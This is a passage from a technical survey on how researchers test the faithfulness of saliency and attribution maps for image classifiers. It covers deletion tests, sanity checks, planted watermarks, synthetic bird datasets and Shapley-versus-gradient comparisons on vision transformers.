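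Rong and colleagues compared eight gradient-based methods, removing either the most important pixels first or the least important first. With a fixed fill colour and retraining, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of the methods, with a correlation of −0.01. IG combined with SmoothGrad was the worst of the four IG versions in one order and the best in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61, and IG with SmoothGrad was the best of the four in both orders.

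The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09. Skipping the retraining cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

A test can give consistent results without being valid, though. Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, and blurred maps did better in 78 of 81 comparisons. ROAD hides the edges of the holes, but a large hole still removes more information than many small ones. Filling from the neighbours also has the same weakness as a blurred baseline: it barely changes pixels inside a uniform area.

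### Scrambling the model

Another approach is to change the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) propose two checks. For the weight check, they replace a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working towards the input, and compare the map at each stage with the original. For the label check, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network has learned nothing useful about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

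Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which takes gradients at a late layer of the network. SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially in the label check. Guided Backprop, a gradient variant that sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed the weight check. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

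For IG and gradient × input, the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to about zero as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. But the absolute values stayed similar, and the bird was still visible in the map. Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's distance from a baseline, so the picture shows through even when the slopes are meaningless. Someone judging the map by eye might have trusted an explanation of a network that had learned nothing.

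The checks are less informative about Shapley-style scores. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which develops a game-based method, reports that every method it compared passed full randomisation on a synthetic dataset. This is expected for methods that work by running the model, because their scores depend entirely on its outputs.

A method can also pass these checks while giving the wrong direction for every feature. A method that returned the gradient with every sign reversed would pass exactly when the gradient passes, because reversing both of the maps being compared leaves their similarity unchanged. The checks can show that a map depends on the model, but not that it does so correctly.

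### Is passing even necessary?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a sanity check because of the task used to test it. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit on a blank background, a map that highlights the digit may be right for a trained network and also reasonable for a random one. They built tasks where the maps for the two networks should differ. In one, each picture joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In these tasks, Guided Backprop's maps changed with the model and highlighted the relevant object, just as plain gradients did. Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example maps, so the result does not establish how reliable Guided Backprop is, but it does show that the original failure depended partly on the pictures.

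Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a flaw in how the checks measure change. A common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, includes the factor

(2σAB + C) / (σA² + σB² + C),

where σA² and σB² are the variances of the maps in a small patch, σAB is their covariance and C is a constant. If both maps are independent random noise, σAB is zero on average and the similarity is close to its minimum. Pure noise therefore gets nearly the best possible result. The gradients of deep ReLU networks can resemble noise, so part of their success in the checks may come from that.

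Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same after randomisation. Randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the procedure. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no higher layer can either, so the correct score for the grass is zero before and after randomisation. Residual networks add to the effect because their skip connections carry signals around the randomised layer. In one such network, the class scores before and after randomisation remained clearly correlated.

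A method whose maps never change with the weights, even when the whole function changes, can't be explaining the model. The criticism doesn't undermine this requirement, but it does rule out ranking methods by how much their maps change, because random noise would rank first. The check still catches real faults. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) applied it to maps built from a network's internal activity without gradients, and found that they barely changed when the part of the network that chooses the class was random, so they can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

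### Do the tests agree?

Tests of faithfulness often disagree. Binder and colleagues compared a test that randomizes the model's weights with one that covers parts of the image with a blurred copy. Guided Backprop did much worse than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on the weight test, but much better than all three on the blurring test, so a researcher could reject or recommend it depending on which test they chose.

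Gevaert and colleagues compared many measures on eight image datasets and concluded that the measures capture different properties. Results on one dataset, including those from the weight check, did not reliably carry over to another. DeepSHAP did not always do better than DeepLIFT, which takes less compute. The study extends earlier work, which had found that details such as the fill colour and the order of removal strongly affected the results.

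Kowsar and colleagues found similar disagreement in 2026, though they tested no Shapley-style methods. On ViT-Base and ordinary photographs, Grad-CAM had the best average insertion score, 0.525. But its average deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.138, about twice the 0.068 of Guided IG, a variant of integrated gradients. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse maps restore the prediction quickly but include a lot of irrelevant area. Measures of whether a map falls on the right part of the picture often disagreed with both scores.

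Insertion and deletion tests can disagree even when both work, because insertion shows which features are enough for a prediction and deletion shows which ones are necessary. The running example has an answer to both questions. Rong and colleagues make a similar point about removing the most or least important pixels first, since a method might be good at finding irrelevant pixels but poor at ranking the important ones.

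An overall winner is hard to interpret. Kowsar and colleagues average each method's rank over six measures, including one for how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. A stable method can score well on that measure even if its maps are wrong, and adding or dropping a measure could change the winner. Someone who wants to know which pixels can be removed without much effect on a network's prediction would learn more from the deletion results alone, reported with the fill colour and the size of the deleted regions.

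## Do the methods find the cause when it has been planted in an image?

Deletion tests and randomisation checks are run without knowing which part of an image the network uses. Researchers can control this by altering the training images so that a network must use a particular part of each picture to be accurate. They can then check whether the maps highlight that part. Zhou and colleagues, who imagined the X-ray network that reads a timestamp, did this with photographs of birds.

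### How to plant a cause

Suppose the task is to tell two similar species of tern apart. The experimenter first relabels the photographs, keeping each label with probability r and swapping it otherwise. If r is 0.5, the new labels are random, so nothing about the bird predicts them. The experimenter then adds a mark, such as a watermark, to every photograph whose new label is "positive" and to no others.

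A network that ignores the mark can then expect to be right only half the time. With 200 test images, its chance of reaching 95% accuracy by luck is less than one in 10^43, so a network that does reach 95% must be using the mark. Zhou and colleagues measure how much of a map falls in the right place with

Σ |si| over the marked region / Σ |si| over the whole image,

where si is the score of pixel i. They expect this share to be close to 100%.

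The region has to include every place where a mark could have appeared, because a missing mark is also evidence. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top, and a map that highlights this space would be correct.

Relabelling separates this design from two earlier ones. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), Yang and Kim expected a high score for a foreground object that always went with the label, even though the background predicted the label just as well. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly, Liccardi and Kim always put dogs on one kind of background and birds on another, and held that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the dog and bird images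 and found that it could classify them accurately from the animal alone, the background alone, or both. A map that highlighted the dog might therefore have been right. Cutting out the dog doesn't settle whether the network used it, because the hole keeps the dog's shape.

### Five kinds of mark

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species from Flickr. They used five kinds of mark: blurring around the edges, dimming in the centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of random pixels, and a text watermark. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and a random kind of mark. About 70% exceeded 95% accuracy.

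They then explained these networks with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP. No method consistently came close to 100%. GradientSHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A map of random noise would have scored about 40%, so GradientSHAP's score was roughly halfway between chance and a perfect result.

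The marked region's share of the total score can be low even when a map looks right, because many weak scores outside the region add up. If the region covers 10% of an image, and pixels outside it score a tenth as much as pixels inside it, the region gets only 53% of the total. Checking only the map's highest point gives a more favorable result. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a small test in which the network relied on a marker in a 5 × 5 corner of the image. When the marker was present, the highest point fell inside that corner in 96% of images for the gradient map and 100% for the Grad-CAM map.

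Absent marks are harder to find. In the bird experiment, the maps often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark when it is there and outputs "negative" by default otherwise, which leaves no obvious place to highlight. Methods that alter the image have a further difficulty because they can easily hide a watermark but not easily draw one. In the textbook's test, the gradient map's highest point fell in the empty corner in only 56% of unmarked images, while Grad-CAM's did in 92%.

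But Grad-CAM doesn't always find the cause. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network that had learned to rely on a red patch often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. The Grad-CAM map for one such sheep didn't reveal the patch's role, but tracing the prediction back to the training images that had influenced it most did.

GradientSHAP also put more attribution on larger watermark text when Zhou and colleagues varied the font size from 7 to 15 pixels, although the networks relied on the text at every size. This is a problem because people need the most help with marks that are hard to see. The other methods showed no consistent trend, and neither did GradientSHAP on the other marks.

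Another experiment tracked the maps while the networks were still learning. As accuracy rises, a network must be relying more on the mark, so the mark's share of the map should rise too. It rose steadily only for GradientSHAP on watermarks. For the other combinations of method and mark, the trend was slight or noisy.

### Does an accurate network use only the mark?

High accuracy proves that a network uses the mark, but not that the rest of the image has no influence on the output. Suppose the output is 4m + b, where m is 1 if the mark is present and −1 if it is absent, and b is a number between −2 and 2 that depends on the bird. The sign of the output always matches the mark, so the network is right every time. But the bird can change the output by as much as 4, so a faithful map should attribute some of the output to it. A network could come to depend on the bird in this way by memorising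 some of the random labels in its training set.

Zhou and colleagues reply that such distractions can cause only a few errors in a network that is more than 95% accurate. This reply is good if influence means contribution to accuracy, but weaker if it means an effect on the output, which gradients and GradientSHAP measure. Some of the missing 31% may therefore be correct.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection to all tests that rely on training, which is that the network may not use everything that was planted. They trained a network on two images, each with a large shape in the centre and a small one near the edge, and it classified both correctly. When they showed it each shape separately, it was still perfect on the small ones but no better than chance on the large ones, so it would have been wrong to count both shapes as the true cause. The same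 doubt applies to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds and treats the whole shape as the correct answer, even though the network may need only the corners to recognise a square.

The bird experiment is less susceptible to this problem. Even if a network uses only the digits of the watermark, a map that highlights them still gets a full score because they lie inside the region.

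### Building the network by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid training altogether by choosing the network's weights themselves. Their main network finds the most common colour among the patches in an image. Its basic component is

I>i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)),

which is 1 for whole numbers above i and 0 for the rest. Subtracting I>5 from I>4 gives a component that is 1 only when x is 5. Three such components, for red, green and blue, recognise an exact colour. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the counts become the logits.

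In this design, every pixel has a known correct score. Pixels of the winning colour raise its probability and should score 1, pixels of the competing colours lower it and should score −1, and the background should score 0. Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels and how much of the relevant area it covers, then combine the two into one number between 0 and 1. A method fails if this number is below 0.5.

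IG failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline matched the images' true background, a very dark grey (20 on a scale from 0 to 255). A person could hardly see the difference, but the network was built to respond unpredictably to colours outside its design, including black. Nobody knows the "true" baseline of a network trained on photographs, so this result supports IG more in principle than in practice.

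DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels and passed when the researchers ignored the signs of its scores. It failed when they looked at positive and negative contributions separately, because it often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. They used the same black baseline that made IG fail, which may partly explain this failure. Black is the correct baseline in a simpler task, where the network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. On that task, DeepSHAP and IG both located the relevant pixels almost perfectly in nearly every image.

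Grad-CAM is designed to find only positive contributions, and it passed the test for these when compared with a blurred version of the correct answer. The comparison did not include plain gradients, and this network would have been a poor test of them because each colour component peaks exactly at the colour it recognises, so its gradient is zero at the inputs that matter most.

Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check the deletion and insertion tests. They ranked the methods by how well they matched the known answer, then compared that ranking with the ranking from each test. For insertion, the correlation was 0.02 when the network reacted to unfamiliar colours and 0.42 when it ignored them. For deletion, it was 0.47 in the first case and 0.61 in the second. This supports the suspicion that unfamiliar inputs distort such tests.

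Failing one of these tests shows that a method can be wrong about a network made of ordinary components. Passing is weaker evidence that the method is reliable, because a network that counts colours has little in common with one that has learned to recognise birds.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, use trained networks but remove features cleanly. They rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the software can redraw any bird with a part missing. Half of the training images had randomly chosen parts removed, so a bird without a beak is not unusual to the network.

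The table gives two of their results for the networks VGG16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, in that order. The first is how often the prediction stays the same when only the parts the map marks as important remain. The second is the rank correlation between each part's score and the drop in the logit when that part alone is removed.

| Method | Prediction unchanged | Correlation with the drop |
|---|---|---|
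| Integrated gradients | 92%, 94%, 86% | 0.34, 0.18, 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | 71%, 61%, 59% | 0.10, 0.08, 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM | 97%, 74%, 67% | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 |

IG was good at finding a set of parts that was enough for the prediction, but poor at ranking the parts by importance. Hesse and colleagues found the same weakness in every method they examined. They suggest that the methods may be unreliable about relative importance, or that one score per area may be too simple a description of the network.

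Some of the mismatch also comes from comparing the scores with the effect of removing one part at a time. With 50 species drawn from 2,592 possible combinations, a few parts are often enough to identify a bird, and removing any one of them may change little. IG can correctly share credit among parts that substitute for each other and still disagree with the effect of removing each part alone, as in the running example. Gradient × input did worse than IG on both measures for all three networks, so its poor results are harder to attribute to this comparison.

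The FunnyBirds study included no SHAP method. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) adds KernelSHAP and plain gradients in an extension that turns the birds into silhouettes and also covers tables and time series. It reports significant limitations in current methods. But KernelSHAP had only 25 evaluations for each silhouette, enough to try every coalition if the image is divided into four segments but not if it is divided into five, so any KernelSHAP errors may come from sampling.

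### Marks that stand out anyway

A map may highlight a planted mark because the network uses it, or only because the method highlights any bright, sharp-edged object. To tell which, a researcher needs a comparison network that can't improve its predictions by using the mark.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the answer. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information. In the third, no training image had a watermark.

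Only the first group depended on the watermark to tell the animals apart. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second group scored about 0.89 on every test set.

The maps hardly reflected this difference. In all three groups, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. For GradientSHAP, the watermark's presence explained 63% of the variation in the area's relative importance. Whether the network had learned from an informative or an uninformative watermark explained 2%. The figures for IG were 64% and 2%.

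Clark and colleagues then reversed the coding of brightness, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about as well. But GradientSHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, and so did IG for the networks whose training images included watermarks. Recoding the pixels can change such scores if the baseline stays at zero, as it did with the two digit classifiers that coded the same pictures differently.

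Their conclusion that the maps mainly reflect what stands out in the picture, largely independently of the model, goes a little too far. A watermark may affect the output of a network that has never seen one, and the third group did perform slightly worse on watermarked images, so highlighting the watermark could be faithful to the output. The researchers also took absolute values and divided by each map's average, which discards any evidence that the watermark pushed the prediction towards "dog" in one group and not in another. Still, a highlighted watermark in an ordinary heat map is almost no evidence that the network has learned to rely on it.

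GradientSHAP's lead in the bird experiment may come partly from its tendency to highlight conspicuous objects, which would fit its better results on larger text. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the watermark's share grew as the networks learned to use it. Clark and colleagues didn't test plain gradients, so their results don't change the ranking of the methods, but they make the size of GradientSHAP's advantage harder to trust.

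### Can people find a cue they don't know about?

In practice, an engineer doesn't know in advance which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They made networks rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that lacked it and measured how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. They classed a network as relying on the cue if this rate was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10%.

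The table shows how closely each method's maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical.

| Method | Hands: network uses the tag | Hands: network ignores it | Dogs: network uses the tag | Dogs: network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
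| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, the plain gradient looked more like the ideal map when the network ignored the tag than when it used the tag. The similarity measure may exaggerate the false alarms, because two mostly blank maps match over most of their area. But it has the same effect in both columns, and a useful method needs a clear gap between them. IG had a clear gap for the hands but not for the dogs. All four methods were poor at revealing that a network relied on background blur.

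Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. SmoothGrad made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier, and the median was still 3 when the researchers had warned them about possible cues. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names.

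The study didn't test a Shapley-style method, so it can't show whether SHAP would have helped. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown cues. It compares the explanations of networks that rely on a cue with those of networks that don't, but an engineer with one network usually has no version free of the cue to compare it with.

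An engineer who suspects a cue can test it without a map, by adding it to some images and running the network again. Maps would be most useful for cues that nobody suspects, but the evidence that maps work is weakest for those cues.

### How much do planted marks resemble real evidence?

Some real cues closely resemble planted ones, such as the tags hospitals print on X-rays and the watermarks photographers put on pictures. Other real cues have no particular location. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which may affect the whole image.

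Real signs of a disease or a species differ more from planted marks. They often spread over a large area, vary between images and overlap with other signs, whereas a mark on randomly relabelled images is the only useful evidence. Zhou and colleagues came closer to the ordinary case by raising r, so that the bird also helped to predict the label. To calculate how much credit the mark should get, they treated the mark and the bird as two players and accuracy as the payoff. A perfect network is right half the time with neither, always with the mark, and at most a share r of the time with the bird alone. The mark therefore adds 0.5 to accuracy if it comes first and at least 1 − r if it comes second. Averaging the two and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives the mark at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or at least 70% when r is 0.8.

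GradientSHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected. Plain gradients stayed within the expected range only for images that had the watermark, and neither method followed the pattern for other kinds of mark. This test is rough because the expected range comes from accuracy, while the maps explain the output. It still suggests that success with a watermark doesn't carry over to less distinct evidence.

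Making the pictures look more realistic may matter less. When Hesse and colleagues used real photographs as backgrounds and added textures to the birds' parts, their measurements barely changed, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. The birds still had five separate parts, though, whereas a tumour in a scan may have no clear edge to cut along.

Planted marks are most useful for ruling methods out. A method that misses a large watermark when nothing else predicts the label is unlikely to do better with a faint shadow on a lung. Before anyone relies on a method, Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" that involves training a network that must use a known feature and checking whether the maps highlight it. The results from Clark and colleagues are a good reason to also train a second network on images where the same mark is placed at random. A hospital could treat a highlighted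 timestamp as evidence that a network uses the timestamp only if the two networks' maps looked clearly different.

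## Which family does better on ordinary images?

Ordinary photographs have no planted mark, so nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses. Researchers hide the parts that a map ranks highest and see how the output changes, or check whether the map falls on the object in the picture. Shapley values have done well when researchers hide whole patches of an image. Studies that check whether maps fall on the object have mostly compared gradient methods with one another, and they don't measure faithfulness directly.

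### From pixels to patches

A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. Backpropagation computes the slope for every one of them in a single pass. A Shapley estimator that follows one random order of the pixels has to run the network about 50,000 times to get only one sample per pixel. Each pixel also adds so little to the output that even a small sampling error would be larger than its score.

Shapley methods for images therefore use larger regions as players, either square patches or segments that follow the outlines in the picture. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the image has 196 players.

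Using regions also changes what the scores measure. Suppose the output is 1 if three pixels are all present and 0 otherwise. With pixels as players, each pixel has a Shapley value of 1/3. Now put two of the pixels in one patch and the third in another, and treat the patches as players. Each patch scores 1/2, because neither changes the output without the other. Adding up the pixel scores by patch gives 2/3 and 1/3 instead. IG gives the same sums if the network multiplies the three values and the baseline is zero, since each pixel again scores 1/3. Both answers are correct, but only the Shapley values for patches describe the effect of removing whole patches.

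Converting pixel scores to patch scores also requires choosing whether to add up the signed scores or their absolute values. If a patch contains one pixel that scores 0.3 and another that scores −0.3, the signed total is 0 and the absolute total is 0.6. The patch could therefore rank last or near the top, depending on the choice.

Gradient methods have their own reason to use patches on vision transformers, because the pixel gradients of these models often show a patch-like grid that has little to do with the picture. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the instability to layers that multiply their input by a quantity that also depends on the input. If a layer computes x × g(x), its slope is g(x) + x × g′(x). The second term can be large and erratic even when g(x) barely changes. DAVE drops that term and averages what remains over small shifts, rotations and noise.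 The resulting maps are smoother and keep their pixel-level detail, but they no longer give the slope of the output.

### Shapley values for patches

Covert and colleagues compared gradient methods with ViT Shapley, in which a trained explainer network predicts the Shapley values of an image's 196 patches. They used ImageNette (photographs from ten ImageNet classes), MURA (X-rays of bones and joints) and Pets (photographs of 37 breeds). The table gives the average probability of the explained class as patches are inserted or deleted in order of score. A better method has higher values for insertion and lower values for deletion.

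| Method | ImageNette: insertion, deletion | MURA: insertion, deletion | Pets: insertion, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985, 0.691 | 0.971, 0.307 | 0.945, 0.388 |
| Plain gradient | 0.950, 0.808 | 0.890, 0.537 | 0.876, 0.519 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.967, 0.930 | 0.897, 0.796 | 0.899, 0.802 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914, 0.937 | 0.899, 0.681 | 0.837, 0.717 |
| Random order | 0.951, 0.951 | 0.849, 0.847 | 0.848, 0.845 |

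ViT Shapley did better than the gradient methods on every measure in the table, and its lead was largest for deletion. Insertion on ImageNette is a weak test because adding patches in random order already scores 0.951. The objects are large, so the network can recognise them from almost any few patches. On Pets, RISE, which averages the output over many random masks, matched ViT Shapley on insertion (0.946) but did worse on deletion (0.505).

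The gradient methods also differed a lot from one another. Plain gradients beat IG on deletion for all three datasets, while IG was slightly ahead on insertion. Using few samples may have hurt IG's scores, since Covert and colleagues took only 10 per image and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300. SmoothGrad's result depended on where the researchers took the gradient. On ImageNette, its deletion score was 0.779 with gradients at the pixels, better than the plain gradient's, but 0.942 with gradients at the patch embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the network converts each patch. The main comparison used the embeddings, so SmoothGrad did no better there than a random order.

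A third measure is what Covert and colleagues call faithfulness. Like sensitivity-n, it correlates the drop in probability when a group of patches is removed with the sum of those patches' scores, but it uses groups of every size.

| Method | ImageNette | MURA | Pets | ImageNette, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.711 | 0.707 | 0.590 | 0.672 |
| Plain gradient | 0.703 | 0.629 | 0.561 | −0.682 |
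| Integrated gradients | 0.403 | 0.201 | 0.437 | 0.294 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.680 | 0.631 | 0.553 | −0.672 |

The high scores in the first three columns are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. If a map gives every patch the same positive score, removing more patches increases their summed score and usually lowers the probability of the true class, so the two correlate even though the map contains no information about the image. This effect, which doesn't raise the results for IG's signed scores, probably explains why SmoothGrad scored 0.703 on ImageNette with the same map that did no better than chance on deletion.

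The last column covers classes that are not in the picture. Removing parts of a fish tends to raise the probability of "chainsaw", so a map with only positive scores predicts the wrong direction. ViT Shapley's signed scores handled these classes much better. But Covert and colleagues took absolute values of the plain gradients before summing them by patch, so the −0.682 is partly due to this processing.

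### How much does the test favour ViT Shapley?

The tests favor ViT Shapley because they hide patches, which is also how it defines a missing feature, and because they use the same fine-tuned classifier whose outputs its explainer learned to predict. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on removal are implicitly related to such tests. RISE is also based on removal, but it had less of an advantage because it hid patches by setting their pixels to zero, while the tests made the network ignore them.

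Covert and colleagues reduced this dependence by training a separate network on images with missing patches and measuring its accuracy instead. Deleting patches in ViT Shapley's order still lowered accuracy fastest. When they retrained a network on the altered images, as in ROAR, several other methods lowered accuracy faster than ViT Shapley. They attribute this to the network using the shape and position of the missing patches. After they removed the network's information about patch positions, ViT Shapley again lowered accuracy fastest when few patches were deleted.

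More accurate Shapley values also did better. On 100 ImageNette images, Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP until it converged, which took between 30 minutes and 2 hours per image. Its deletion score was 0.589, better than ViT Shapley's 0.691. ViT Shapley's estimates had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the converged values. This suggests that ViT Shapley succeeds because it approximates Shapley values, not because of a quirk of the explainer.

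Once trained, the explainer takes about 10 milliseconds to explain all ten classes for an ImageNette image, compared with 230 for plain gradients and 1,237 for IG. Counting its 19 hours of training, the explainer becomes faster overall than IG only after about 56,000 images.

These tests are good evidence that Shapley values are better than gradients at identifying which patches a vision transformer needs. None of the tests made small changes to pixels, so they don't show which method better measures the effects of such changes.

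### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Covert and colleagues tested only vision transformers, in several sizes. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on a wider range of networks, covering eight architectures. It used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet in which every object is outlined. The pointing game, one of its measures, is the share of images in which the map's highest point falls inside a box around the object. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so picking points at random would score about 0.6.

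| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

GradientSHAP beat the plain gradient on six of the eight networks and tied on one, though both were close to chance on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad beat GradientSHAP on all eight. These results do not compare the two families, because none of the 13 methods estimates Shapley values from coalitions. GradientSHAP averages gradients without evaluating any coalition, and Nishankar and colleagues class it as a gradient method.

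A method that did well on one network often did badly on another. Across pairs of networks, the rankings of the methods had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. Grad-CAM fell from near the top on ResNet-50 to below chance on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that takes less compute and spreads information more evenly over the image. Results from convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 therefore don't reliably show which method to use on a transformer.

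The pointing game is also very easy to do well on, because a map that always peaked near the centre of the picture would score well without using the network. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each map's total that falls inside the object's exact outline, where chance is 0.18. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network. Grad-CAM, which had a perfect pointing-game score on Swin-B, scored 0.51 on this measure, and the plain gradient scored 0.44 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on ViT-B/16. They did not apply this stricter measure to GradientSHAP or IG.

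Nishankar and colleagues' test of faithfulness correlation barely separated the methods. Every average lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and no method was consistently ahead across the eight networks. These values aren't directly comparable with the 0.7 that Covert and colleagues reported for a measure of nearly the same name, because the two studies altered very different amounts of the image. Nishankar and colleagues changed 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the picture, which hardly affects most predictions, while Covert and colleagues removed anything from no patches to all of them.

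A related measure, which hides 448 pixels at a time, gave mixed results. The plain gradient did better than GradientSHAP on ResNet-50 (0.138 versus 0.034) but worse on ViT-B/16 (−0.050 versus 0.025). Differences between methods on this measure fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for testing several measures.

### Finding the object is a different task

An outline shows where the object is, but a network may be using other parts of the image. Suppose 70% of a network's output for "parachute" comes from the sky and 30% from the canopy. A faithful map would put 30% of its total on the canopy. A map that highlighted only the canopy would get a perfect score for location but would leave out the sky, which contributed more to the output.

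In ordinary photographs, the ViT Shapley maps often highlighted the sky around parachutes, the face of a man holding a fish, and the clothes of a man holding a chainsaw. Covert and colleagues take these as signs that the classifier relies on the background. They chose not to score maps against regions marked by people, because those regions show what a model should depend on, which may differ from what it does depend on. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use location as one of several measures, but warn that a faithful map will score badly on it if the classifier uses the surroundings.

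The size of a map's regions affects the result too. Grad-CAM often works on a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a standard image. A tumour smaller than a cell can fall between two cell centres, and the map's peak then can't land on it however good the scores are. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target needs to cover about four cells to avoid this. On brain scans, adding a finer layer to their own version of Grad-CAM raised the share of peaks inside the tumour from 26% to 43%. On photographs with larger objects, the same change raised it only from 91% to 95%. The network and its predictions didn't change, so the improvement came entirely from how they built the map.

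### Do larger networks give better maps?

Cedro and Chlebus (2026) also score explanations by location in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They trained 11 networks of different sizes on chest X-rays of COVID patients, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and explained the networks' predictions with five methods. If an expert's outline contains 1,000 pixels, their main measure is the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that fall inside it. A random map would score about the fraction of the image that the outline covers.

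In 48 of 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes, there was no significant difference. The largest network scored best in 11, and smaller networks matched or beat it in the other 31. Most differences were small. A user therefore can't expect a larger network's maps to highlight the object more accurately, but the study doesn't show whether those maps describe the network more or less faithfully.

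The same data can be used to compare methods. These are the scores for ViT-B/16.

| Dataset | Random map | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | 0.18 | 0.293 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| Pets | 0.30 | 0.343 | 0.350 | 0.348 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

On the COVID images, the plain gradient beat GradientSHAP for all 11 networks, the reverse of the usual result in the pointing game. IG and GradientSHAP differed by at most 0.004 on every network and dataset, as expected for such closely related methods.

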